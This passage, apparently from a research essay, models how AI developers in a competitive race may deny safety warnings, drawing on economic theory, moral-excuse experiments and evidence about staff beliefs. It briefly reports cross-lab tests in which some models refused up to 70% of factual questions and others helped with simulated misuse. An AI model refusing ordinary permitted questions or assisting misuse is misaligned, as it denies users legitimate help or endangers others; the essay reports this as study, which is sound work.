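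Ending collective denial can take fewer developers than starting it. If all four are in denial and one visibly holds back, the comfort for the others drops from 1.54 to 1.18, just under the cost, and they begin to accept the news. With an s of 0.45, two would have to hold back.

A rival that presses on does the same damage whether it is in denial, understands the danger and gambles anyway, or never saw the evidence. One developer's moral hazard can therefore produce sincere denial in another. The model assumes that everyone sees the same news, but real developers keep many test results to themselves. A company that privately discovers a flaw in a method all its rivals use will expect them to press on, which makes the discovery harder to accept. Publishing the finding would at least give them the chance to hold back.

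The threshold for denial also depends on who loses from each developer's mistakes. In the race of four, suppose a law made each developer lose 2 from its own error and still lose 1 from each rival's error. The threshold would rise from 0.31 to 0.59. If each developer instead lost 1 from its own error and 2 from each rival's, the threshold would fall to 0.18. Making companies pay for the harm they cause should therefore discourage denial, while making the whole industry suffer for one member's accident should encourage it. Both predictions assume that people deny less when they lose more from error, but Mayraz's experiment with small payments found no such effect.

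The payoffs also assume that an unsafe system brings its maker only harm. If the system earned its maker 1.5 before the harm began, a developer that fully accepted the bad news would still continue, because 1.5 exceeds the combined 1.2 in effort and harm. Denial might make its executives feel better, but it would not change what they did. Denial adds to the danger only when accepting the news would have changed the decision.

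A company has no hopes or fears of its own, so the s in these formulas describes whoever makes its decisions. The formulas therefore fit a developer with a dominant chief executive better than one where the board, the safety staff and the investors all have a say. NASA's managers and engineers held very different views of the same shuttle, and an AI developer could be just as divided.

### When one reckless developer is enough

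So far, each developer that presses on adds its own share of the harm. Some people expect something worse, in which the first sufficiently powerful unsafe system destroys everyone and it makes no difference how many others follow. Suppose that after bad news a single developer pressing on is enough to cause a disaster that costs every developer D. Denial is then stable once s reaches

(m/δ + c) / (q[v − (n − 1)r + D])

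and realism is stable up to

(m/δ + c + δD) / [v − (n − 1)r]

Here D is 4 and the other values are as before. A lone developer has no rivals that could cause the disaster, so the earlier formulas give its thresholds, with d equal to 4.

| Number of developers | Realism is stable up to an s of | Denial is stable from an s of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.04 |

Almost all of the effect comes from the first rival in denial. Once one rival denies the news, disaster is coming whatever anyone else does, so a developer that also denies it loses only the 0.2 in effort. The disaster is no longer a reason against denial, just as it was not a factor in the decision to deploy first in Tan's model. But people who expect the disaster still dread it fully, so even those with very weak feelings about the future prefer not to believe in it.

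If its rivals are realists, however, a developer that denies the news causes the disaster on its own. It loses 4.2 and gains hope worth 1.4 times s, so denial is worthwhile only if s is above about 3. Realism is therefore stable at almost any s. A worse disaster makes both denial and realism stable over a wider range of s. If D doubles to 8, denial is stable when s is above 0.02 and realism when s is below 5.9.

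But this realism depends on confidence in every rival. If one of four developers is certain to press on, any other with an s above about 0.04 will find denial more comfortable than the truth. Usually a developer can only guess. With an s of 0.4, a developer that has always been realistic does better to remain so until it thinks the chance that at least one rival is in denial is above roughly two thirds. That allows it a good deal of doubt about a single rival, but less about each of several:

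| Number of rivals | Chance of denial in each rival at which realism stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 7 | 16% |

These figures suggest that more competitors make realism less safe, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one company that is in denial. The thresholds for s alone suggest the opposite. The severity of the disaster, D, barely matters here. With three rivals, raising D from 4 to 100 moves the figure only from 30% to 34%.

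*Making Sense of the Death Race* is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. The piece describes inventors who deluded themselves, such as Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. It calls such self-deception normal among scientists but warns that AI companies are a more complicated case. The model supports that caution, because a developer with an s of 0.4 would face the facts if it were alone or trusted its rivals to face them, whereas Midgley needed only his own enthusiasm to deceive himself.

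### Leaving the tests undone

Information avoidance can also spread between rivals. In one version of Bénabou's model, people prefer to learn their fate later. He gives a formula for one kind of this preference, with γ as its strength. When γ is zero, people don't care whether they find out sooner or later.

In the first race, with d at 1 and a test that reveals for certain whether the systems are safe, that formula implies that a lone developer runs the test as long as γ is below 0.36. In a race of four, it is stable for everyone to test when γ is at most 0.64, and for no one to test when γ is at least 0.14. At a γ of 0.2, a lone developer or a pair always tests, while all the developers in a race of three or four may decline to. Denial follows the same pattern when s is 0.4.

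If only one of four competing developers tests, it has a 10% chance of learning that its rivals are about to cause it a loss of 3. Testing can't prevent that loss, only the loss of 1.2 from the developer's own mistake. If the rivals also test, bad news leads everyone to hold back, so each developer has much less to fear from the result.

Bénabou thinks people in a group or market often can't avoid informative signals, so the more common problem is what they do with that information. That seems right for dangers that outside researchers can find in a released model. It is less true when only the developer can examine the model.

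### Money already spent

By the time developers receive a warning, they have already built data centres, issued shares and hired people for the plan it threatens. Bénabou's model of financial markets describes how such commitments affect belief.

In that model, many investors build up a stock of some asset, such as houses or a new kind of security. They then receive news about demand and decide whether to add more. Later they sell everything at a price that falls as the total supply rises. They can't sell before then, and nobody can bet against the market.

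Other people's optimism then has two opposing effects on an investor. It lowers the eventual price, which makes adding more a worse mistake but also reduces the value of the investor's existing holdings. Anyone who accepts the news has to recognise that loss at once. The second effect can be stronger when the existing holdings are large compared with what the investor might add.

Suppose each of many developers owns 10 units of computing capacity and can add one more at a cost of 1. There is a 95% chance that demand for AI turns out as hoped, in which case each unit will be worth 1.2. If demand disappoints, each unit will be worth 0.5 when no developer adds capacity and 0.1 when they all do. Let s be 0.28, and let denial have a direct cost, m, of 2.

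| After bad news | Rivals are realists | Rivals are in denial |
|---|---|---|
| Realist looks forward to | 5 | 1 |
| Denier looks forward to | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Comfort of denial (difference × 0.28) | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Cost of denial, including the loss on the new unit | 2.5 | 2.9 |

A developer accepts the bad news if its rivals are realistic and denies it if they are deluded. A newcomer with only 2 units would accept it either way, because the comfort of denial would be worth less than 1. Bénabou describes this as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people who have invested more are more likely to continue despite bad news.

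His Proposition 7 needs correcting. It gives a condition for both outcomes to be possible in a market, but no market can meet the condition as printed, because it requires the cost of new capacity to be above one figure and below a smaller one. Working through his payoffs shows that both outcomes can still exist, but only if denial itself lowers a developer's payoff enough. In the example, m has to be above about 0.47. Below that, a developer's own sunk investment still pushes it towards denial, but its rivals' denial no longer creates a second stable outcome.

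Bénabou expects such manias where there is a plausible story about a lasting change in the economy, an early period of rapid investment, great uncertainty about the result, and assets that owners can't easily sell. He names new technologies as a typical case. As evidence, he cites a study by Foote and co-workers of banks that issued mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. The banks kept many of the securities themselves. Their analysts understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell, but gave that possibility very little weight, even after prices had begun to fall nationwide. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its stock on its last day, although they presumably knew how to diversify.

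All the banks had the same data and had seen the same long rise in prices, so this evidence, like that of the mortgage managers who bought houses at the peak, doesn't show that optimism spread from one bank to another.

The market model concerns demand rather than safety, but it becomes relevant when a safety warning would delay the models that a company built its data centres to train. If the data centres can run existing models for paying customers in the meantime, the delay costs the company less and the warning is easier to accept. *Racing to Ruin* makes a similar assumption, that firms keep earning from what they have built after they stop developing. The pressure towards denial should be strongest in a company whose borrowing makes sense only if the next generation of models arrives on time.

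Shares that employees can't sell have the same effect when their price depends on models that don't exist yet. Bénabou also counts skills that are useful in only one industry. A researcher who has spent ten years learning to train very large models has a strong motive to believe that training them is safe, even without owning shares. A general software engineer has a weaker motive, as does a cloud provider that can rent the same machines to other customers.

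### Regulators with a stake in the boom

Bénabou thinks regulators and politicians would normally correct an industry's optimism while they can still prevent the damage, because a crash hurts their reputations. Once so much has been invested that heavy losses are unavoidable if the news is bad, they too have a reason to believe that things will end well. They then fail to take measures that would have limited the damage.

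Suppose a crash would reduce a regulator's reputation by 10. Early on, intervening would prevent the whole loss, so a regulator that accepts the bad news has nothing to dread. Later, intervening would still leave a loss of 6. Accepting the news then prevents a loss of 4 but adds dread equal to 6 times s, so a regulator that can believe all is well prefers to do so if s is above 0.67. If the unavoidable loss grows to 8, that threshold falls to 0.25.

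Timing matters more here than independence from the industry, because this regulator takes no money from anyone. An official who approved the data centres, or a minister who promised growth from AI, could reach this position without meeting a lobbyist. Bénabou mentions that Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, did not heed warnings from Edward Gramlich, one of its governors. He extends the argument to academics and policy advisers who have built their reputations on a view that a crisis would discredit. That applies to economists who have promised a boom from AI, while a critic who has long predicted disaster has the opposite stake.

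### Races that unfold over time

The race above happens once, so no developer can stop, watch what its rivals do and then respond. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can do this. Each firm keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends only on the firm that is further ahead. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

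If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they do not race past a certain point. A firm at that point can end the race by stopping, because it knows that its rival, left alone at the frontier, will prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

Whether a firm stops also depends on how much it trusts its rival to stop. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. In the version of their model where both firms would already be better off stopping together, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. If trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end. A rival in denial would behave much like the crazy type, so a developer's reputation for ignoring bad news could keep a realistic competitor racing, even if nobody in the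 industry is actually in denial.

Two stable outcomes therefore do not prove motivated belief, because developers with accurate beliefs can also get stuck in a race when each expects the others to continue. One way to tell the cases apart is to offer developers a pause that binds everyone. Realists in a dangerous race should accept it, while developers in collective denial should refuse because they expect to do well by continuing. In the race of four, each developer in denial would value continuing together at 0.66 after subtracting effort, compared with 0 for stopping.

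In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support. These statements are only weak evidence against complete denial among the industry's leaders. A leader gives up nothing by agreeing to a pause that nobody can enforce, and can welcome a general pause while still explaining away warnings about the company's own model.

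In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can slow down, pause and resume development while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what that research can make safe. The firms can either race or keep pace with safety research. Only racing lasts when the risk is low, either pattern can last when it is intermediate, and only keeping pace lasts when it is high. Faster progress on safety favours restraint, and so does openness, because a firm that can hide its latest models for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

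Their model assumes both firms know the risk. Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety research would then raise profits by 5% a year without any danger. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off keeping pace once that risk is above 5% a year. But if the true risk is 8% and both firms explain away enough evidence to believe it is 4%, each would turn down a binding agreement to slow down, even if it trusted its rival completely.

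## Does competition supply excuses for optimism, or expose it?

In June 2025 Elon Musk said he had stopped dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because "it's happening whether I do it or not" and he would rather take part than watch, according to the online companion to If Anyone Builds It. Economists call this the replacement excuse, the argument that someone else would do the harmful thing anyway, so doing it oneself changes nothing. AI developers often add that whoever took their place would be less careful.

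The excuse that someone else would do it anyway predates the current competition among AI developers. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would just have found another finance chief, though he added that this "doesn't excuse it".

Competition makes a developer's excuses for optimism about safety more believable, because its rivals are real. But competition could also expose that optimism, because rivals can look for flaws in one another's products and hire one another's staff, and customers and investors can compare developers.

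### How much of the excuse is true

Suppose again that five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 18.5%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 15.1%. But its customers and researchers may move to the other four and speed them up. If that raises each one's risk to 4.8%, the total is 17.9%, so stopping has lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points.

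So a developer can honestly say that its restraint would make little difference to the odds, but that doesn't make the difference unimportant. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a difference of 0.6 percentage points amounts to 6,000 expected deaths. The calculation also assumes that the other four developers wouldn't change their behavior, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credibly cautious firm makes its competitors slow down.

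The claim that a rival would be worse is harder to defend. Suppose the five developers' risks are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, and that if one stopped, a rival picked at random would take over its work. The claim would be true for the two safest developers, but replacing either of the two most dangerous would reduce the risk. Across all five, the increases and decreases cancel. Most developers can still be right if one rival is unusually reckless. If the risks were 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% and 8%, four of the five would be safer than the average of their competitors. But all five can't be right, and the most dangerous developer would find the belief just as comfortable as the others do.

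Employees can make the same argument about their jobs. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* describes an imagined OpenAI researcher who sees the danger but reasons that turning down the job would barely change the odds of disaster, while taking it brings a salary of six or seven figures. This is roughly right for one person, but refusing still has a small effect, because the company loses time replacing a skilled researcher and probably ends up with someone it ranked lower.

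### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who defend racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If that is right, a developer that stops alone simply loses. Critics of this description, including the AI researcher Katja Grace, reply that the race may be a different game.

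The answer depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose two developers are evenly matched. Each gets a payoff of 1 for winning with a safe system, −1 for losing to a safe rival, and −9 if there is a disaster, which only the winner's system can cause. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

| | Risk of disaster is 5% | Risk of disaster is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It presses on alone | 0.50 | −0.50 |
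| Both press on | −0.45 | −1.35 |
| It holds back alone | −1.40 | −2.20 |

At 5%, pressing on is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But at 15%, pressing on is better only if the rival does too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a deer together but will settle for a rabbit if they expect to be alone. An agreement to hold back can then last without punishments, because neither side wants to break it as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

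The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk of disaster rises above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning safely and D is the harm from a disaster. Here this threshold is 10%. It falls to 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and rises to 50% if the two are equal. A leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing within their own lifetime may put W very high, and so may see a prisoner's dilemma where most of the public would see a stag hunt.

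Trust still matters in a stag hunt. At a risk of 15%, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 63% likely to do the same. At a risk of 30%, that threshold falls to 26%. A developer that is more pessimistic about the technology can therefore cooperate with a rival it trusts less.

Suppose the true risk is 15%, but both developers have persuaded themselves that it is 5%. Each would then want to break an agreement that it would want to keep if it knew the true risk. They could sincerely say that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though their own optimism created it.

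The assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous also favours racing. If each system instead has an independent 15% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster when both developers press on is about 28%. Pressing on alongside the rival is then worth −2.5, compared with −2.2 for holding back alone, so the developer should stop even if its rival won't. The replacement excuse fails completely, because a second dangerous system adds to the danger from the first.

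The companion to If Anyone Builds It suggests that some of these arguments may have come after the decision to build. Engineers now say that China would otherwise get there first, but nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began in 2015, and people who believed both outcomes would be horrible would at least have raised the idea of a treaty. This is suggestive evidence, but a reason can become true later, and few people saw Chinese developers as close rivals in 2015. The point about treaties is also weaker now because the heads of several developers have since expressed support for a slowdown.

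### What an excuse does for the person who uses it

Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, model why people want excuses. People care somewhat about not harming others, and they want to seem decent to themselves and to others. An excuse is a story that lets them act selfishly and still seem decent. It may play down the harm, exaggerate what they would lose by holding back, or suggest that their choice makes no difference. It doesn't have to be true, as long as people find it somewhat plausible.

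In the model, a person with strong morals holds back only if the harm they expect to prevent is greater than

[c/β − μ(vH − v̄)] / vH

Here c is what this person gives up by holding back, β is their self-control (1 means perfect), μ is the weight of reputation and self-image, vH is how much they care about harm, and v̄ is how much people care on average. If c and β are 1, μ is 0.3, vH is 2 and v̄ is 1, the threshold is 0.35.

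Suppose an executive holds back a release because they believe its expected harm is 0.5, but would go ahead if they believed it was 0.3. They could justify the release by lowering their estimate to 0.3. They could also keep the estimate at 0.5 and decide that there is a 40% chance a rival will do the same harm anyway, in which case holding back would prevent an expected harm of only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

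Leaders of AI developers can press on with a clear conscience if they believe either that AI is not dangerous or that their rivals will never stop. Competition may therefore make it less necessary to deny the danger. Leaders who hold the second belief can talk openly about catastrophe and still continue. If they deceive themselves, it is likely to be about their rivals. However, this excuse relieves only guilt. People who expect a disaster whatever they do still dread it, and dread is the motive for denial in Bénabou's earlier model.

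Bénabou and colleagues also study how excuses spread. Someone who passes on an excuse protects their own reputation but also gives the listener an excuse to use. People who never face the temptation don't need the excuse, and in the model they stop it from spreading. Excuses should therefore spread most easily in a community where nearly everyone builds AI, even if its members work for competing companies. Bénabou and colleagues assume that a story can change what people believe, which has to be tested with experiments.

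### Mice, vaccines and missing norms

Falk and colleagues offered each of 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy laboratory mouse, and 46.0% took the money. Participants learned afterwards that the mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have gassed. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight, knowing that eight mice would die if any member took the money. Of these people, 58.6% took it, and every mouse in every group died. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

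The same pattern appeared with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead, compared with 58.3% in groups. When the groups unexpectedly played again, having learned that someone had destroyed the donation, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the choices of people deciding alone barely changed.

In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too, and only 2 of 30 groups saved the donation. In the first round, 43.3% of those who went first took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% of them took it. If developers behave similarly, one that holds back and sees a rival go ahead will be much less willing to hold back next time.

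Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway, using a market with five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines, and the last trades earned the two traders only cents. When each person could trade one unit, 16% of participants tried to make these low-profit trades, compared with 32% when each could trade three. The share rose to 83% when anyone could supply or buy everything, so that others could make any trade a person refused. Traders were also more active when told that many others had been active in an earlier session.

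The traders rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they still recognised the norm even as their willingness to follow it collapsed. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion from a series of experiments on whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish choices. Their results fit the idea that a clear social norm limits the excuse's effect. Together, the findings suggest that a norm against reckless releases could help, but that developers who agree with it may still break it once they feel replaceable.

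Being replaceable seems to matter more than competition itself. In a 2013 study, Falk and Szech found that 45.9% of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, and 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the difference but traced it to repetition, since people in the market had decided many times and the others only once.

Huber and co-authors (2023) invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs and ran 45 of them, chosen at random, with 18,123 participants. In the pooled results, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect varied widely between designs, by about 1.6 times the typical margin of error of a single design. We therefore can't judge how much competition worsens moral behavior in general from any single experiment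 of this kind, including the ones with mice and vaccines.

### Does the excuse change what people believe?

All of these participants knew what harm they would do, so none could convince themselves that the mouse might survive the gas. The experiments are therefore evidence about conduct rather than belief, and they support the rival explanation that developers see the risk and gamble anyway.

The participants had to guess what others would do, and they had a motive to be cynical. To check for this, Falk and colleagues paid 87 outsiders to estimate how often all seven other members of a group would choose the donation. The outsiders' estimates did not differ significantly from the participants'. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance, which was about 0.2%. The participants therefore had a better excuse available than they realized, and they did not exaggerate it.

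In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) found more signs of distorted beliefs in a survey experiment with 2,369 Germans. Participants chose between products such as a cheap flight and a more expensive train journey, and for some, real money or carbon reductions were at stake. Those who read that someone else might take the seat were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight, and their estimates of how many others would choose it were 3.7 points higher.

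Another group read that the seat might stay empty if they didn't take it, which suggests that fewer people want to fly. Yet estimates of how many would fly rose by 6.0 points, and the share of participants who chose the flight themselves rose by 12.1 points. Danzer and Holzmann think people may have raised their estimates to make flying seem more acceptable. But participants gave these estimates after making their own choices, and people often assume that others are like them, so self-deception may not be needed to explain the increase. These results are preliminary, and in a later experiment Holzmann (2026) found that the rise in total harm was consistent with people actually replacing one another, rather than with their beliefs about being replaced.

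None of this shows that the excuse makes people think a dangerous technology is safe. Developers have more freedom to deceive themselves than the participants did, because they have to judge the harm as well as their rivals' intentions, and Mayraz's students were most biased when the evidence was hard to interpret.

### Rivals who look for flaws

A developer that finds a flaw in a competitor's model can win customers by publicising it. Rivals also have the skill to find such flaws, and a motive to keep looking after the model's makers have persuaded themselves that it is safe. Their bias towards finding fault can be useful, much as opposing lawyers can bring out facts that neither side would volunteer about itself.

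Competition exposes one company's mistake more readily than a mistake the whole industry shares, and collective denial concerns shared beliefs. Suppose a developer gains 10 units of new business by exposing a flaw, but outsiders then check its own models and it loses 20 if they find the same problem. If the chance of that is 30%, the developer gains 4 on average by speaking up, but at 60% it loses 2 on average and does better to stay quiet. Customers may also dismiss a rival's warning as marketing.

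In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated by running their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Claude models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

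A company that wanted only to confirm that it was the safest would hardly have published praise for a competitor's model, as Anthropic did for o3. But the tests were voluntary and covered models already on the market, so they could not stop a release. Developers also have commercial reasons to refuse competitors access, which they don't have with independent evaluators. In late July, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said access for safety testing would continue.

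### Staff who can move

People with good offers elsewhere have less reason to share their employer's illusions, because they can leave before a failed plan does them much harm. They can also speak more freely, since losing the job would hurt less. People who have worked for two developers, as Jacob Coxon had, can check the belief that "we are safer than our rivals" against their own experience.

Changing jobs can help protect people from a company's failure, but not from a catastrophe that would reach them wherever they worked. In the earlier example of an engineer under a manager in denial, the engineer loses 0.75 from the manager's mistake and 0.35 from denial, and s is 0.3. Suppose that 0.65 of the 0.75 is lost pay and reputation, which the engineer could avoid by changing jobs. That leaves only 0.1 to dread, so the comfort of denial drops to about 0.25, less than the 0.35 lost from denial,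 and the engineer faces the facts.

Suppose instead that 0.65 is the engineer's share of a disaster that would affect everyone. Changing jobs avoids only the other 0.1. The comfort of denial is still worth about 0.38, more than the engineer loses by it, so even an engineer who can leave at any time remains in denial. Mobility should make staff realistic about whether a product will sell or a company will survive, but much less so about a disaster they can't escape by changing jobs.

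It is also weaker in practice, because unvested shares tie people to one employer and confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell the next one.

### Customers, investors and share prices

Customers can punish a developer whose models leak data or give dangerous advice by taking their business elsewhere, and the developer can't easily explain away that loss. But customers mostly notice harm to themselves. A bank choosing a model cares whether it will mishandle accounts, and has little reason to pay more for one whose developer is less likely to endanger strangers. Buyers can also use the replacement excuse, that someone else will buy if they don't, as both buyers and sellers did in the market for cancelled vaccines.

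Investors have a better reason to look for bad news, because they can profit by selling before others find out. The economists Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin found that on the day of the Challenger disaster, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by nearly 12%, while those of the three other main contractors fell by 2 to 3%. Investors had singled out the responsible company months before the presidential commission reported, but there had been no such warning in its share price before the shuttle exploded.

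Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the risk should lower the company's value by no more than $5 billion, even if every investor judges it correctly. A share price can therefore reveal false optimism about a company's profits while reflecting very little of the danger to everyone else. It reflects almost none of the danger from the worst disasters, because an investor who bets against the developer can't collect if the markets are gone.

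## What is known about beliefs inside AI developers?

Petitions, interviews, surveys and the developers' own decisions to pause are better evidence of what AI staff believe than share prices, which can't reveal those beliefs. Most of this evidence still fits more than one explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations for releasing a model despite a warning sign lead to different predictions about what people say in private and what would change their minds. The table also includes public relations as an explanation, because a company's statements may not match what its staff believe.

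| Explanation | Private opinions | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated belief | Calm, and sincerely so | Estimates follow people's stakes, and bad news moves them less than good news of the same strength |
| Moral hazard | Staff admit the risk | They take less risk if they would bear more of the harm, but their estimates stay the same |
| Selection | Calm | Recruits were just as calm before they joined |
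| Public relations | More worried, or less worried, than the company sounds | The difference appears when people can speak anonymously |
| Honest disagreement | The same as in public | Opinions follow starting assumptions, whatever people's stakes |
| Justified confidence | Calm | Their forecasts turn out to be right |

Testing the prediction about good and bad news requires several rounds of evidence. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. If a bad test result should double the odds of danger and a good one should halve them, an unbiased engineer who sees one of each will return to 10%. An engineer who halves the odds after the good result but raises them by only 41% after the bad one ends at 7.3%. After five such pairs the estimate is 1.9%, although the evidence has cancelled out exactly. A fixed bias towards reassuring evidence would cause the same drift,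 so researchers would also have to compare people with different stakes.

### Mortgage managers and their own homes

After the American housing market collapsed, many people suspected that the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at what such bankers had done with their own homes, probably their largest assets. Bénabou cites this study as evidence that the bankers believed what they said.

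They drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes each had owned. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding. The analysts worked for similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom, so rising pay alone should not explain a difference between the two groups. They also compared the managers with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

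Managers who knew about the bubble should have sold homes before the crash, or at least stopped buying them. Adding up the study's annual rates for the bubble years, 2004 to 2006, gives the following totals:

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 9 | 13 | 11 |

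The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the managers made 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, the analysts 7.0 and the lawyers 8.2. Adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes, a gap as large as that between the managers and the analysts would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap between the managers and the lawyers could easily be due to chance.

The managers' trading also cost them money. By the end of 2010, their performance relative to keeping the homes they owned in 2000 was 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Among the managers, those who issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who invested in them.

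So it is unlikely that most of these managers foresaw the crash and hid what they knew. But the results don't show why they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even someone who weighed all the available evidence rationally might have missed the bubble. The managers had bought more homes than the others in 2002, before the bubble years, so some of the gap may reflect their tastes or circumstances. The issuers' poor results fit motivated belief, since their business depended on selling the securities, but they also fit selection. The study also couldn't establish whether managers had protected themselves with other investments.

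### An equivalent test for AI staff

A similar test for AI staff needs a private decision that depends on their view of safety and that their employer doesn't influence. Selling company shares is a poor choice because many AI staff can't sell theirs. Cheng and colleagues also avoided using employer stock because loyalty affects whether people keep it.

Pension savings are also weak evidence of what people inside AI developers believe. Someone who expects a disaster has less reason to save for old age, but so does someone who expects AI to make everybody rich. Even a sincere belief in a 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected value of retirement savings by only 10%, a change too small to detect in people's accounts.

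How staff use AI at home would better show whether they think a particular model is safe enough. Researchers could ask a developer's engineers whether they let its latest model handle their bank accounts and private email, and whether they trust a rival's model of similar quality with the same tasks. Engineers at companies that don't build such models could answer the same questions for comparison.

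Paid forecasts would measure the other beliefs more directly. Suppose staff privately predict how many serious security incidents their company's models will cause over the next six months, and earn more if they are accurate. Outside engineers read the same internal reports and make their own predictions. Both sets of predictions can then be compared with the number of incidents that occur, say eight.

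| Staff with many shares | Staff with few shares | Outside engineers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8 | Motivated belief |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Selection, or a bias unrelated to shares |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Staff see the risk, and any reckless release is a gamble |

If only four incidents had occurred, the staff who predicted four would have been right to be calm. The result of one round could be luck, so the comparison would need many rounds. The payments would mainly discourage people from repeating the company line, because higher pay for accuracy did not reduce sincere bias in Mayraz's wheat-price experiment.

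People with many shares also tend to be more senior, and may have joined early because they were optimistic, so it would be better to compare the same people's beliefs before and after a date on which they can sell. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing should create such dates. In Mayraz's equation, a stake that multiplies the odds of safety by 2.7 lowers an employee's estimate of the risk from 10% to 4%, so the estimate should return to 10% after they sell everything, whereas moral hazard predicts that selling will not change it.

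### What staff have said

Without a test like that, the main evidence is what staff have chosen to say. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

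Staff took little risk by signing the petition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Its text also attributes companies' inability to slow down alone to "intense competitive pressure", so signatories could agree with it without criticising their own managers. The petition is strong evidence that employees of these companies can express worry about AI in general, but much weaker evidence about how they judge their own employer's next model.

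Some researchers have won concessions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash.

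These researchers are unusually hard to replace, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They can be frank without much risk. Their dissent fits the prediction that people with good offers elsewhere have less need to share a manager's illusions, but it doesn't show what the other employees think.

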